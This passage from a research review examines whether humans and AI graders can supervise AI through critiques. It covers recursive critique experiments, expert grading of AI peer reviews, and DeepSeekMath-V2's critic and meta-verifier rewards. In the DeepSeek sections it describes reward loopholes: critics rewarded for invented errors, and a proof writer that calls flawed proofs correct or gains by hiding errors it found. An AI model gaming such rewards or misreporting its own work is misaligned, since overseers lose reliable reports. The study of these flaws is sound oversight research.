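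Participants at the higher levels could also ignore the critiques. They still had the question and both answers, so they could solve the problem themselves or compare the answers again.

Majority voting is an imperfect control for this extra information. A vote uses the same amount of work but counts only the options chosen, whereas a participant can read the reasoning and notice that a lone dissenter has found the mistake. A closer control would give someone four separate answers with explanations and ask for a decision. If that person did as well as someone who read two answers and two critiques, the benefit would come from reading more people's reasoning rather than from judging critiques instead of answers.

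Wen and colleagues offer three explanations for the gains. One is that the higher levels shift people's attention from details to more general questions, such as whether an argument holds together. This fits the shorter times in Chinese reading, but not the times in mathematics. The shift might also be a risk, because some errors are in the details. For example, the farm-tools question depends on whether a pot is for medicine or for cooking.

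Another explanation is that each level gives the next one an organised starting point. This is much the same as saying that the gains come from extra information. A supervisor might not mind, because critiques are meant to provide useful information about an answer. But under this explanation, the results support using critiques as an aid, as in OpenAI's experiments with summaries, more than they support the idea that people can grade a critique when they cannot judge the answer.

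Their third explanation is that people compare two things better than they rate one thing alone, as research on marking schoolwork has found. Participants compared pairs at every level above answering, so this could help explain why critiques were more accurate than answers. It does not explain why a critique of critiques would be easier than a critique, since both involve comparing a pair.

### People supervising Qwen

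People who supervise an advanced AI will often be worse than the AI at the task. To imitate this, Wen and colleagues chose harder questions and had two AI models do every step except the last. They used the last two multiple-choice questions from high school mathematics exams, usually the hardest, and reading questions from an exam for university students of English. The models were the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open model family that newer models have since far surpassed.

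The AI answered each question, criticised its own answers, and then criticised those critiques. A person took over at one of the levels and picked an option after reading what the AI had written. The table gives the percentage right at each level, from first to last.

| | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 72B | English, 7B | English, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person answering alone | 43.8 | 43.8 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
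| AI answer | 46.1 | 63.3 | 52.3 | 65.6 |
| Person's critique of AI answers | 53.1 | 68.8 | 59.4 | 67.2 |
| AI critique | 47.7 | 61.7 | 61.7 | 65.6 |
| Person's critique of AI critiques | 56.3 | 70.3 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| AI critique of critiques | 50.8 | 64.1 | 64.8 | 68.0 |
| Person's third-level critique | 54.7 | 65.6 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

Wen and colleagues compare each person's score with the AI's score at the level below, because that is the work the person was supervising. By this measure people did better than the AI in 10 of 12 cases, by up to 8.6 points. This is encouraging because the same people were less accurate than the AI when they answered alone.

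These results give less support to the idea that each further level is easier. People were less accurate at the third level than at the second in three of the four columns. The drops were small (1.6 to 4.7 points), and accuracy rose by 7.8 points in the fourth column, so the scores may just be noisy. But they do not show the steady improvement that Wen and colleagues found when people judged other people's work.

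In mathematics, having a person rather than the AI take the last step helped. People's critiques were 5 to 7 points more accurate than the AI's critiques at the same level. In English there was no clear difference, with people doing slightly better than the AI in two cases and slightly worse in two.

A possible reason is how much the participants knew. They could solve 44% of the mathematics questions alone, probably including some that the AI got wrong, so they could correct some of its mistakes. In English they scored 34%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. If this is the reason, it is a problem for supervision, because people added least where they most needed help. With only one test in each subject, though, it's hard to be sure.

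Wen and colleagues also removed every question that the models always got right or always got wrong, reasoning that nearly identical outputs would leave nothing to compare. This is reasonable for studying comparisons, but an AI most needs a supervisor on the questions it always gets wrong. On such a question, both answers are wrong and the AI's critiques will probably defend one of them, so the person has to find the right answer without help and despite misleading arguments. In practice, a supervisor could not remove these questions without already knowing the right answers.

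### When both inputs are wrong

Wen and colleagues also ran the procedure with AI models alone, on five sets of questions about mathematics, science, common misconceptions, general academic knowledge and short passages. With most models, critiques at any level did not reliably beat the accuracy of the first answers. In an earlier study, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly et al. had GPT-4 criticise its own solutions to number puzzles, graph-colouring problems and planning tasks, and its performance collapsed. It improved a great deal when a reliable outside program checked the solutions instead. Most of that benefit remained when GPT-4 was simply prompted again after a failed check, so detailed criticism added little.

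Two models looked more promising when Wen and colleagues kept only the harder questions, which a model got right sometimes but less than 70% of the time. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy rose from 31.7% for answers to 34.6%, 35.2% and 35.9% at the three levels of critique. Some of the first rise is probably regression to the mean, because they had picked questions the model scored low on. Qwen's third-level critiques did better than a vote among five critiques on all five sets of questions, though by less than 1.3 points on four of them. Those by the other model, Gemma 2 9B, did worse than the vote on three of the five sets.

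The most useful result comes from splitting the cases by whether the two outputs a model was judging were right. The table shows how often the model chose the right option in each group.

| Model and level | Both right | One right, one wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, critique | 64.3% | 42.3% | 13.6% |
| Gemma, critique of critiques | 89.8% | 46.5% | 4.8% |
| Gemma, third level | 92.8% | 51.1% | 2.7% |
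| Qwen, critique | 98.4% | 55.5% | 1.1% |
| Qwen, critique of critiques | 97.1% | 55.7% | 1.6% |
| Qwen, third level | 98.9% | 52.3% | 1.3% |

The middle column comes closest to directly testing whether judging gets easier. Picking one of the two outputs at random would score 50%. Qwen did only slightly better and did not improve at higher levels. Gemma improved, but only from 42% to 51%. It could score below 50% because it sometimes chose an option that neither output had chosen. The test is somewhat unfair to the higher levels, since the models are more likely to still disagree after a round of critiques if the question is hard.

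A critic can in principle reject both inputs, but when both were wrong, the models recovered the right answer in only 1% to 14% of cases. Gemma's critiques did so most often, but when both inputs were right, they gave a wrong answer more than a third of the time. At higher levels, Gemma was much better at keeping right answers and much worse at correcting wrong ones.

This limits how much extra levels can achieve. Suppose two AI answers are each right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 16% of questions, so a judge who is right unless both answers are wrong would score 84%. If the answers are always wrong on the same questions, both are wrong on 40%, and the same judge would score 60%, no better than a single answer. With the success rates of Qwen's critiques in the table, the scores would be about 62% with independent errors and 59% with shared ones.

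Newer models would probably be much better than Qwen and Gemma at choosing between a right answer and a wrong one, which would raise the 62% towards 84%. Choosing better would not help on questions where both answers are wrong. Wen and colleagues suggest using several models as critics, or training critics to produce more varied critiques. Either would help only if the critics made different errors, but AI reviewers of the same scientific paper tend to make overlapping criticisms.

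## Scientists checking human and AI criticisms of Nature-family papers

An overall grade for a review can hide one false criticism among several good ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* describes a study that avoided this by having scientists grade each criticism separately. The 45 scientists spent 469 hours grading 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The papers covered the physical, biological and health sciences, and most came from *Nature Communications*. Each scientist graded criticisms of papers in their own subfield.

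The human criticisms came from referee reports that the journals had published. The AI criticisms came from three agents, built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which were leading models in late 2025. Each agent had the manuscript as the referees first saw it, along with any figures, supplementary files and code. It could run programs and search the web, but the researchers blocked the publishers' sites so it couldn't find the referees' reports. Each agent could make at most five criticisms and had to support each one with quotations.

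### Three questions in order

The scientists asked up to three questions about each criticism:

1. **Is it correct?** The main point has to be right and clearly stated. The instructions told scientists to answer no if they had any doubt.
2. **Does it matter?** A correct criticism is significant, marginally significant (such as a typo) or not significant, which means the review would be better without it.
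3. **Is the evidence sufficient?** Scientists answered this only for correct criticisms that were at least marginally significant.

To pass all three, a criticism needs the top grade on the second question.

One paper reported that its sensor took 800 measurements a second. Gemini objected that the code supplied with the paper limited the sensor to about two a second. A grader can answer the first question by comparing the two rates, which do conflict. The conflict matters because the paper analyses signals of up to 400 cycles a second, which a sensor taking two measurements a second can't capture. The evidence is sufficient because anyone can look up the code. Both scientists who graded this criticism passed it on all three questions.

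Other criticisms failed on an earlier question. Claude criticized an air-pollution study for ignoring a known bias in climate models, but the scientist found where the manuscript corrects for it, so the criticism failed the first question. GPT-5.2 pointed out that a battery paper reported efficiencies above 100%. This was true, but the graders considered it minor because such readings are a familiar measurement error in that field.

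### Fewer correct criticisms, but more that mattered

For each paper, the scientist also picked the best and worst human referees. The table shows averages across papers. The significance score runs from 0 to 2 and covers only correct criticisms.

| Critic | Correct | Significance | Sufficient evidence | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated referee | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
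| Lowest-rated referee | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The AIs made more false or unclear criticisms than the best referee, but more of their correct ones mattered. Only GPT-5.2's lead on passing all three tests was statistically significant.

The limit of five criticisms probably helped the AIs here, although the researchers describe it as a stricter bar for them. A critic who can make only five points will leave out the typos first, and the instructions also told the agents to raise only significant issues. The referees had no limit and averaged 8.8 criticisms each. The top-rated referees received 544 grades that passed all three tests, compared with 259 for GPT-5.2. (Both totals count a criticism twice if two scientists passed it.) GPT-5.2 had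 the higher precision, but an author would have received about twice as many useful criticisms from the best referee.

The scientists also knew which criticisms came from an AI, which could have made them stricter or more lenient. A grade of "not correct" didn't always mean that a criticism's claims were wrong. One scientist wrote that the claims in a criticism by Claude were "actually fine" but rejected it because it relied on a study published two years after the paper. Although the researchers matched graders to subfields, some graders couldn't fully check the criticisms. One accepted four AI criticisms of another paper as reasonable while admitting to not being an expert in the analysis they concerned.

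### What the AIs got wrong

The researchers sorted 260 of the scientists' comments on AI weaknesses into 16 types. The most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that the AI didn't know what was normal in the field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail to reproduce its analysis. The detail was missing, but the scientist explained that experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keep such material internal. Claude called an ecology paper's models weak because they explained 5% to 36% of the variation in biodiversity. "I think the AI does not understand how hard ecology is!" wrote the scientist, who found 36% impressive.

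Another 46 comments made excessive demands. For example, Claude objected that a study of brain disorders used gene data from healthy people. The scientist agreed but thought the authors had no realistic way to fix this. In 37 cases the AI said something was missing that was in the paper. Gemini claimed that a paper on a new MRI scanner never described its imaging methods, apparently because that part of the methods section had no subheading. The researchers blame such errors on agents losing track of details when they summarise long material to save space.

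A careful grader without much expertise could catch the missing-information errors by searching the paper, but would probably accept the complaint about particle physics because it is accurate and sounds reasonable. The most common weakness is therefore also one of the hardest for a non-expert to notice.

The AIs were good at laborious checks. Scientists praised their statistical and methodological criticisms in 45 comments and their reading of code in 28. One paper claimed large improvements in predicting how proteins interact. GPT-5.2 found that the code used the test data to choose which version of the model to keep, which makes the results look better than they are. The scientist checking this criticism confirmed it in the code, where the test score was named as if it came from separate validation data.

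### When critics miss the same flaws

Journals use several referees partly so that one can catch what another misses. This works less well if they all tend to miss the same things.

To measure overlap, the researchers had GPT-5.4 compare 65,704 pairs of criticisms of the same paper. A pair overlapped if both made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. After correcting for GPT-5.4's estimated error rate, they found overlap in 20.9% of pairs from two different AIs, 3.4% of pairs from two referees, and 5.1% of pairs from an AI and a referee.

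The true gap between AIs and people may be less than sixfold. Referees' longer lists include minor points that nobody else would raise, which lowers their overlap. The correction is also uncertain, and without it the figures are 20.7% for AIs and 6.0% for referees. In panels of three, only one member made 45% of the referees' criticisms, compared with 24% of the AIs' criticisms. The AIs still repeated each other more, even though each had fewer criticisms to repeat.

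The study's figures also show how much this repetition costs. A single AI raised 36.3% of the referees' criticisms that had passed all three tests. If three AIs each had a separate 36.3% chance of raising any given criticism, together they would raise

1 − (1 − 0.363)³ = 74%

The three AIs actually raised 59.2%, almost exactly what the same formula gives for two independent AIs (59.4%). When none of three AI critics raises a problem, a supervisor should therefore be wary of counting that as three separate checks.

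Mixing people and AIs worked better than using AIs alone. The researchers counted the criticisms that passed all three tests and that no other panel member had made. Three referees produced 3.9 of these per paper. Two referees and an AI produced just as many, while giving the author fewer criticisms to read (21.4 instead of 25.8). Three AIs produced only 1.8. This count is somewhat unfair to the AIs because it leaves out any flaw that more than one critic caught. The AIs also found some flaws that the referees missed. About 26% of the AIs' criticisms had no counterpart in any referee's report, and 82% of those were correct.

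*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) is more positive about combining AIs. It compared Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and a group of cheaper models, and called them "decently complementary". The three overlapped on about 32% of what at least one of them flagged. The paper also found that human reviewers and AIs mostly flagged different paragraphs, which is another reason to combine them.

### How often a second expert agrees

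Two scientists independently graded 908 of the criticisms, from 27 papers. They agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.28. The appendix to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* gives the counts behind these figures:

| Verdicts on correctness | Criticisms |
|---|---|
| Both scientists said correct | 743 |
| One said correct, the other said not correct | 129 |
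| Both said not correct | 36 |

Of the scientists' 1,816 verdicts, 201 (11%) were "not correct". Two people who each rejected 11% of criticisms at random would agree on about 80% of them, both accepting 79% and both rejecting 1%. The scientists agreed on 85.8%, which is 5.5 points above chance out of a possible 19.7, and dividing the first number by the second gives the kappa of 0.28.

The two kinds of verdict weren't equally reliable. When one scientist accepted a criticism, the other also accepted it 92% of the time. When one rejected a criticism, the chance that the other did too was

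2 × 36 ÷ (2 × 36 + 129) = 36%

This is more than three times the 11% expected by chance, so the rejections are informative. But one expert's opinion that a criticism is a false alarm is weak evidence, because a second expert would disagree nearly two-thirds of the time.

The researchers prefer another measure, Gwet's AC1, which gives 0.82 for correctness. It assumes that little agreement is due to chance when nearly all the verdicts are the same, and for these data it puts chance agreement at about 20% instead of 80%. AC1 reflects how rarely the scientists disagreed, but a supervisor who wants to catch false alarms needs to know how reliable the rejections are.

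The scientists' judgments seem to have been much more reliable for AI criticisms. Kappa, which measures their agreement beyond chance, was 0.47 for AI criticisms and 0.12 for the referees' criticisms. If both scientists rejected about the same share, a second scientist would have confirmed a rejection roughly 54% of the time for AI criticisms and 20% for human ones. These are estimates because the researchers don't give separate counts. One possible reason for the difference is that the AIs had to state a main point and quote their evidence, which gave the scientists something definite to check. Referees often wrote informally, so the scientists first had to work out what the criticism meant. The AIs' mistakes may also have been more obvious.

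The scientists agreed on significance only 59.9% of the time (kappa 0.31). This matters because GPT-5.2's lead over the best referee in passing all three tests came mainly from its significance scores. Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between critics rather than create one, so the lead isn't just noise, but it could still depend on what this group of scientists considered important.

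### The cost in expert time

The 469 hours covered 3,868 grades, including the second grades, or about 7.3 minutes per grade. This includes the time scientists spent reading the paper and comparing the reviewers overall. The researchers also say that a paper took about three hours on average, which would be closer to five minutes per grade. Having two experts grade each criticism would take between 10 and 15 minutes in total per criticism.

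For each paper, a scientist spent about 4.3 hours grading about 35 criticisms from up to six reviewers. Jan Leike estimates that reviewers together spend about twelve hours assessing a NeurIPS paper, so if there are three or four of them, grading six reviews takes only a little longer than writing one. Grading would save less time for someone with only one AI critique, because four criticisms at 7.3 minutes each would take about half an hour, but the grader would still have to read most of the paper.

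### Replacing the scientists with an AI grader

To avoid repeating this work for every new model, the researchers tested whether AIs could do the grading. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the same 908 criticisms, with access to the papers and code. Their correctness grades matched the first scientist's 82% to 88% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the second scientist's grades. The researchers conclude that the AIs were at or near the human level of agreement.

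But a grader that approved every criticism would match a scientist 88.9% of the time, because 88.9% of the scientists' verdicts were "correct". Claude, the best of the three, averaged 86.6% across the two scientists. Matching people this often is therefore not good evidence that an AI can recognise a false alarm. GPT-5.4 accepted 13 of the 36 criticisms that both scientists had rejected. It also rejected the sound criticism about the sensor's sampling rate, on the grounds that the authors might not have used the code they supplied.

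A more useful question is whether an AI grader can separate good criticisms from bad ones. The researchers had GPT-5.4 remove every criticism it thought failed any of the three tests. The table shows averages per paper, using the scientists' grades to determine which criticisms actually passed.

| Panel | Criticisms | Passed all three | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three referees | 25.8 | 11.2 | 43% |
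| Three referees, after filtering | 11.8 | 6.5 | 55% |
| Three AIs | 12.7 | 7.5 | 59% |
| Three AIs, after filtering | 9.4 | 5.9 | 63% |

The filter helped with the referees' criticisms, although it removed 42% of the good ones. It did little better than random deletion on the AIs' criticisms, removing 33% of the bad ones and 21% of the good ones. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to use one AI to grade another's critiques, though newer models may do better.

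The researchers also used an AI grader to build PeerReview Bench, a test of AI critics on 78 of the papers. Precision is the share of a critic's criticisms that the AI grader passes on all three questions. Recall is the share of the referees' best criticisms that the critic also makes. Of the 12 models tested, ten had an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) between 41% and 51%, led by Claude Opus 4.5 at 50.9%. The scores are low partly because the models were limited to five criticisms per paper, while the referees had made an average of ten good ones. Allowing GPT-5.4 fifteen criticisms raised its F1 from 41.4% to 58.6%, the best score on the project's website, CMU Paper Reviewer's *Expert Annotation Study*.

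The precision figures are much more generous than the scientists were:

| Critic | Passed all three, according to scientists | Passed all three, according to the AI grader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% |

The AI grader ranked the three critics in the same order as the scientists did, so it may be useful for comparing models. But it exaggerated the differences between them, and its 88.9% for GPT-5.2 is a poor guide to how many criticisms an expert would accept. This may be partly because it was instructed to count a criticism as significant if addressing it would genuinely help the paper. The researchers also warn that an AI grader may be biased when it judges critics from its own model family.

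### AI reviews of 22,977 conference papers

AAAI-26, a large AI conference, used AI critics on a much bigger scale. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received an AI review as well as human reviews. The AI reviews were clearly labelled and gave no score or recommendation. The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance, then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

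The conference invited authors and reviewers to rate the reviews, and received 5,834 responses. People rated whole reviews by how far they agreed with a series of statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria, with the largest leads on identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61). They were rated worse for overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38), making technical errors of their own (0.22) and giving unhelpful suggestions (0.11). This is similar to what the scientists found with the *Nature* papers.

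However, respondents were self-selected, and authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than reviewers did. Authors at NeurIPS gave lower marks to reviews that recommended rejecting their papers, and an AI review with no recommendation would have avoided that penalty. People also complained about the length of the AI reviews, and length alone can raise a review's grade. Among the conference's reviewers and senior staff, 47% thought the AI had found something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% thought it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

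Biswas and colleagues also tested the system by having an AI insert one error into each of 783 copies of published papers. Another AI judged whether the reviews caught the error. The full system caught 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for the same kind of model given a single prompt. It did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on errors of significance (45%), such as misplaced claims about how the work relates to earlier research.

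The stage that looked specifically for problems of significance had caught 53% of those errors, so the system found some flaws and then left them out of the final review. People who rate only the final review can't see these omissions. If developers shorten the reviews because readers find them too long, they will need planted flaws or a similar check to make sure they aren't removing real criticisms along with trivial ones.

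## DeepSeek's second checker for mathematical proofs

DeepSeek used graded critiques to train a critic, whereas the scientists who graded criticisms of *Nature* papers wanted to compare critics. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary prose, criticises them and grades its own criticisms.

Developers usually train models to do mathematics by rewarding correct final answers. But many proofs have no final answer to check, and a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Shao and colleagues report that models trained on final answers often accept proofs with obvious logical flaws.

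### A right score for invented reasons

The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, had a language model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs. A complete, rigorous proof scored 1, a generally sound one with minor errors or missing details scored 0.5, and one with a fatal error or serious gap scored 0.

They then trained a critic, which they call a verifier, to list a proof's issues and score the proof on the same scale. They used reinforcement learning, and the reward was

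format × (1 − |critic's score − expert's score|)

where format is 1 if the critique has the required layout and 0 otherwise. A critic that gives 0.5 to a proof the expert scored 0 therefore earns half the full reward.

This reward ignores the list of issues. Suppose step 6 of a proof swaps two limits without justification, which is a fatal error, and the expert scores the proof 0. A critic that also scores it 0 earns the full reward of 1, even if it missed that error and instead claimed, wrongly, that step 3 divides by zero.

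In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a cruder version of this problem. They rewarded a critic only for saying correctly whether a proof was valid, which random guessing achieves half the time. Some critiques with looping or garbled reasoning happened to reach the right verdict, and rewarding them made such reasoning more common. Once it appeared, training often collapsed within five to ten steps. Yang and colleagues fixed this by having another model reject garbled critiques, and their largest critic's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.4%. But that model doesn't check the mathematics, so it would still accept a fluent objection to an error that isn't there.

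### Grading the critique as well

To close the loophole, mathematicians graded a set of the critic's critiques, and Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict the grades. It reads the problem, the proof and the critique, but no reference solution. A critique gets 0 if every issue it reports is invalid and 0.5 if only some are. If all the issues are valid, it gets 1, or 0.5 if its wording is inaccurate or the score it gives the proof doesn't fit those issues.

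The critic's reward then became

format × score accuracy × critique quality

where score accuracy is the term in brackets in the earlier formula. The table applies both rewards to critiques of the proof with the fatal sixth step, assuming that the meta-verifier grades them correctly.

| Critique | Score it gives the proof | Old reward | Critique quality | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the error in step 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
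| Invents an error in step 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Names the real error and invents another | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Names only a real misprint | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Finds nothing wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The critique that invents an error now gets no reward. The critique that finds nothing wrong still gets the top grade for quality, because Shao and colleagues instruct the meta-verifier to accept such a critique even if the proof has obvious errors. It gets no reward only because a mathematician had already scored the proof 0.

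The new reward also gives the critic little reason to be thorough. If a proof has two fatal errors, naming either one justifies a score of 0 and earns full reward. One error is enough to reject the proof, but naming only one is less helpful to someone trying to repair it.

### Rewarding honest self-criticism

Shao and colleagues next trained a model to write proofs, using the critic's scores as a reward. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the critic easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded the self-assessment too:

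reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × score accuracy × critique quality)

The critic assigns the proof score. Score accuracy now measures how close the writer's score for its own proof is to the critic's, and critique quality is the meta-verifier's grade for the writer's self-assessment.

| Critic's score for the proof | Writer's self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calls it perfect | 1.00 |
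| 1 | Calls it worthless | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | Names the minor errors and gives 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | Calls it perfect | 0.50 |
| 0 | Names the fatal error and gives 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | Calls it perfect | 0 |

A writer that produces a worthless proof earns 0.24 if it reports the flaws honestly and nothing if it calls the proof perfect. A correct proof earns far more, so the writer does best by finding and fixing its errors before it finishes. If it scores a worthless proof 0 without naming a flaw, it earns at most 0.12, because the score doesn't fit the issues it reports and its critique quality is therefore at most 0.5.

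These rewards penalize honesty when the writer finds an error that the critic misses. If the error is fatal, a writer that reports it earns only 0.76, because its self-assessment disagrees with the critic's score, while a writer that calls the proof perfect earns 1.00.

### Labelling new proofs without people

As the proof writer improved, its errors became subtler and mathematicians needed more time to score its proofs. Shao and colleagues replaced them with a procedure that uses three numbers, n, m and k:

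1. The critic writes n independent critiques of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each critique that reports an issue m times. The critique counts as confirmed if a majority of the checks support it.
3. If at least k of the critiques that give the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score. If no critique's issues are confirmed, the proof gets a 1. In any other case, the researchers discard the proof or send it to a mathematician.

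Suppose n is 8, m is 5 and k is 2. Two critiques give the proof a 0 because of step 6, one gives it 0.5 because of a misprint, and five report no issues. The meta-verifier runs five checks on each of the three critiques that report issues. At least three of the five checks support each critique of step 6, so the proof gets a 0. If only one critique had mentioned step 6, the procedure would not have labelled the proof, because it needs two confirmed critiques at the lowest score.

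Repeating the search helps when the critic finds a flaw only some of the time. If each try has a 30% chance of finding it, the chance that eight independent tries all miss it is

0.7⁸ = 5.8%

If k is 2 and the meta-verifier confirms every real flaw, the procedure would label about 74% of such proofs as flawed. It would leave about 20% unlabelled because only one critique finds the flaw, and wrongly label the remaining 6% as correct.

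This calculation assumes that the critic has the same chance of finding every flaw. Suppose instead that it has a 60% chance of finding each flaw in one half and no chance of finding any in the other. Its average is still 30%, but eight tries now miss just over 50% of flaws, nearly all of them from the second half, and 64 tries would still miss 50%. The meta-verifier can't help with these because it checks only the issues that a critique reports. It can filter out false alarms, but catching missed flaws depends on repeated sampling.

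A missed flaw could also harm the critic's later training. The procedure gives the proof a 1, and the proof goes into the critic's training data with that score. If a later version of the critic finds the fatal flaw and scores the proof 0, its score accuracy is 0, so it gets no reward.

### Evidence and missing comparisons

With the meta-verifier in the critic's reward, the average quality of critiques on a validation set, as scored by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The critic's scores for proofs stayed equally accurate. Because training rewarded the critic for satisfying the meta-verifier, the quality score would probably have risen even if the critic had not invented fewer errors but had only learned to phrase doubtful objections in ways the meta-verifier accepts.

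The average also includes critiques that report no issues, which nearly always get a high grade. If half the critiques reported no issues and all of those got a 1, the average for the rest would have risen from 0.70 to 0.92. The improvement in fault-finding could therefore be larger than the rise in the overall average.

The automatic labels entirely replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues write that the labels "aligned well with expert judgments", but give no rate of agreement.

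Mathematicians graded the system's competition proofs. For each hard problem, the system wrote 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each, then revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 critiques, for at most 16 rounds. It fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from China's 2024 olympiad, both gold-medal results. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. When it didn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its proofs.

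These results are good evidence that the critic could guide a search for correct proofs. They don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed, because Shao and colleagues didn't report results for a system trained without it. The researchers could have had mathematicians compare critiques from critics trained with and without the meta-verifier. They also didn't report what happens to the proof writer if the self-assessment term, which has a weight of 0.24, is removed from its reward.

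### Whether reported errors are easier to check

Shao and colleagues justify the automatic labels by arguing that checking reported issues is easier than finding them, and that models learn to check from fewer examples. They give no figures for either claim, but Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested the first in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, judge research-level proofs as a whole and, separately, whether a particular reported error was real and serious enough to invalidate a proof.

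They measured how often the model could tell a good item from a bad one when given one of each. Guessing would score 0.5, and the model scored 0.68 on whole proofs and 0.90 on reported errors. The gap is large, although the two tests differed in their items as well as the task, and some of the reported errors may have been easy to dismiss.

Recchia and colleagues found no such advantage for arguments about computer programs. Many of those arguments reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. Nie and colleagues asked the model about one specific error at a time, so a correct overall verdict was less likely to sway it.

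They then built a system that splits a proof into smaller and smaller parts, searches each part for errors, and checks every reported error separately. They compared it with asking the model repeatedly for a verdict on the whole proof and rejecting it if enough verdicts were negative. The table gives the percentage of invalid proofs rejected when each method could wrongly reject at most 5% of valid ones.

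| Method | Putnam problems | Research-level problems |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated verdicts on the whole proof | 38.4 | 35.9 |
| Search for errors, then check each one | 70.4 | 58.0 |
| The same, with a specially trained checker | 89.6 | 62.3 |

Some of this gain must come from searching more thoroughly rather than from checking errors separately. Asking for more verdicts on whole proofs wasn't a substitute, since the benefit soon levelled off. Training the checker didn't help on a third set of problems, where the share of invalid proofs rejected fell from 84.7% to 83.2%.

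Better checking could spare mathematicians from reading many invalid AI-written proofs. If one research-level proof in 20 is valid, they would read about 13.8 proofs to find each valid one when using repeated verdicts, 9.4 when using the new system, and 8.5 when using the trained checker. Nie and colleagues also report that their system found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints.

Checking a critique may add little when a developer can run many independent critiques. In *ScalePRM* (2025), Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues labelled the steps of mathematical solutions in several ways, then trained models on the labels and tested how well they found errors. Models trained on labels from a single check scored 63.9. Running 16 checks and choosing one that agreed with the majority verdict raised the score to 66.6, and having the model criticise and revise that check raised it only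 to 66.9. Taking a majority vote on each step separately did best, at 67.5.

### Comparing critiques with experts' notes

A meta-verifier can also penalise omissions if it is given the errors the critique should have found. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, had mathematicians annotate 888 AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. The annotators marked the first fatal error as well as any minor ones, because the earliest mistake in a proof is often harmless. A model then graded other models' critiques against these notes, partly on whether they covered the errors. Its grades agreed with experts' 96.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues likewise found that giving AI graders a human critique for comparison made them much more reliable.

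Many critics scored lower when their reasons were checked too. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% with an adequate explanation, so about a quarter of its correct rejections rested on wrong or incomplete reasons. The average drop across all the models tested was 12.3 points. GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 of them it treated something harmless, such as a conventional omission, as a serious error.

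Kong and colleagues also ran the comparison missing from DeepSeek's paper. They trained one critic on its verdicts alone and another on the meta-verifier's grades, then tested both on 94 new proofs.

| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Trained on verdicts | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Trained on graded critiques | 66.1% | 72.1% |

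Grading the critiques helped, but most of the improvement in rejecting invalid proofs came from the verdicts alone. The extra 4.8 points correspond to at most four or five proofs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The meta-verifier in this comparison also had experts' notes, so the result doesn't establish that DeepSeek's version, which has none, would help as much. Training with the notes would require experts to annotate every new proof.

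### Errors that every checker misses

Kong and colleagues' final system runs its critic eight times and accepts a proof only if all eight runs approve it. A single run rejected 77% of invalid proofs. All eight runs approved 15% of invalid proofs, compared with fewer than one in 100,000 if their errors had been independent. The share of valid proofs accepted fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%, when independent errors would have cut it to 19%. The critic mostly made the same judgements each time, so the extra runs rejected few valid proofs but also let many of the same invalid ones through.

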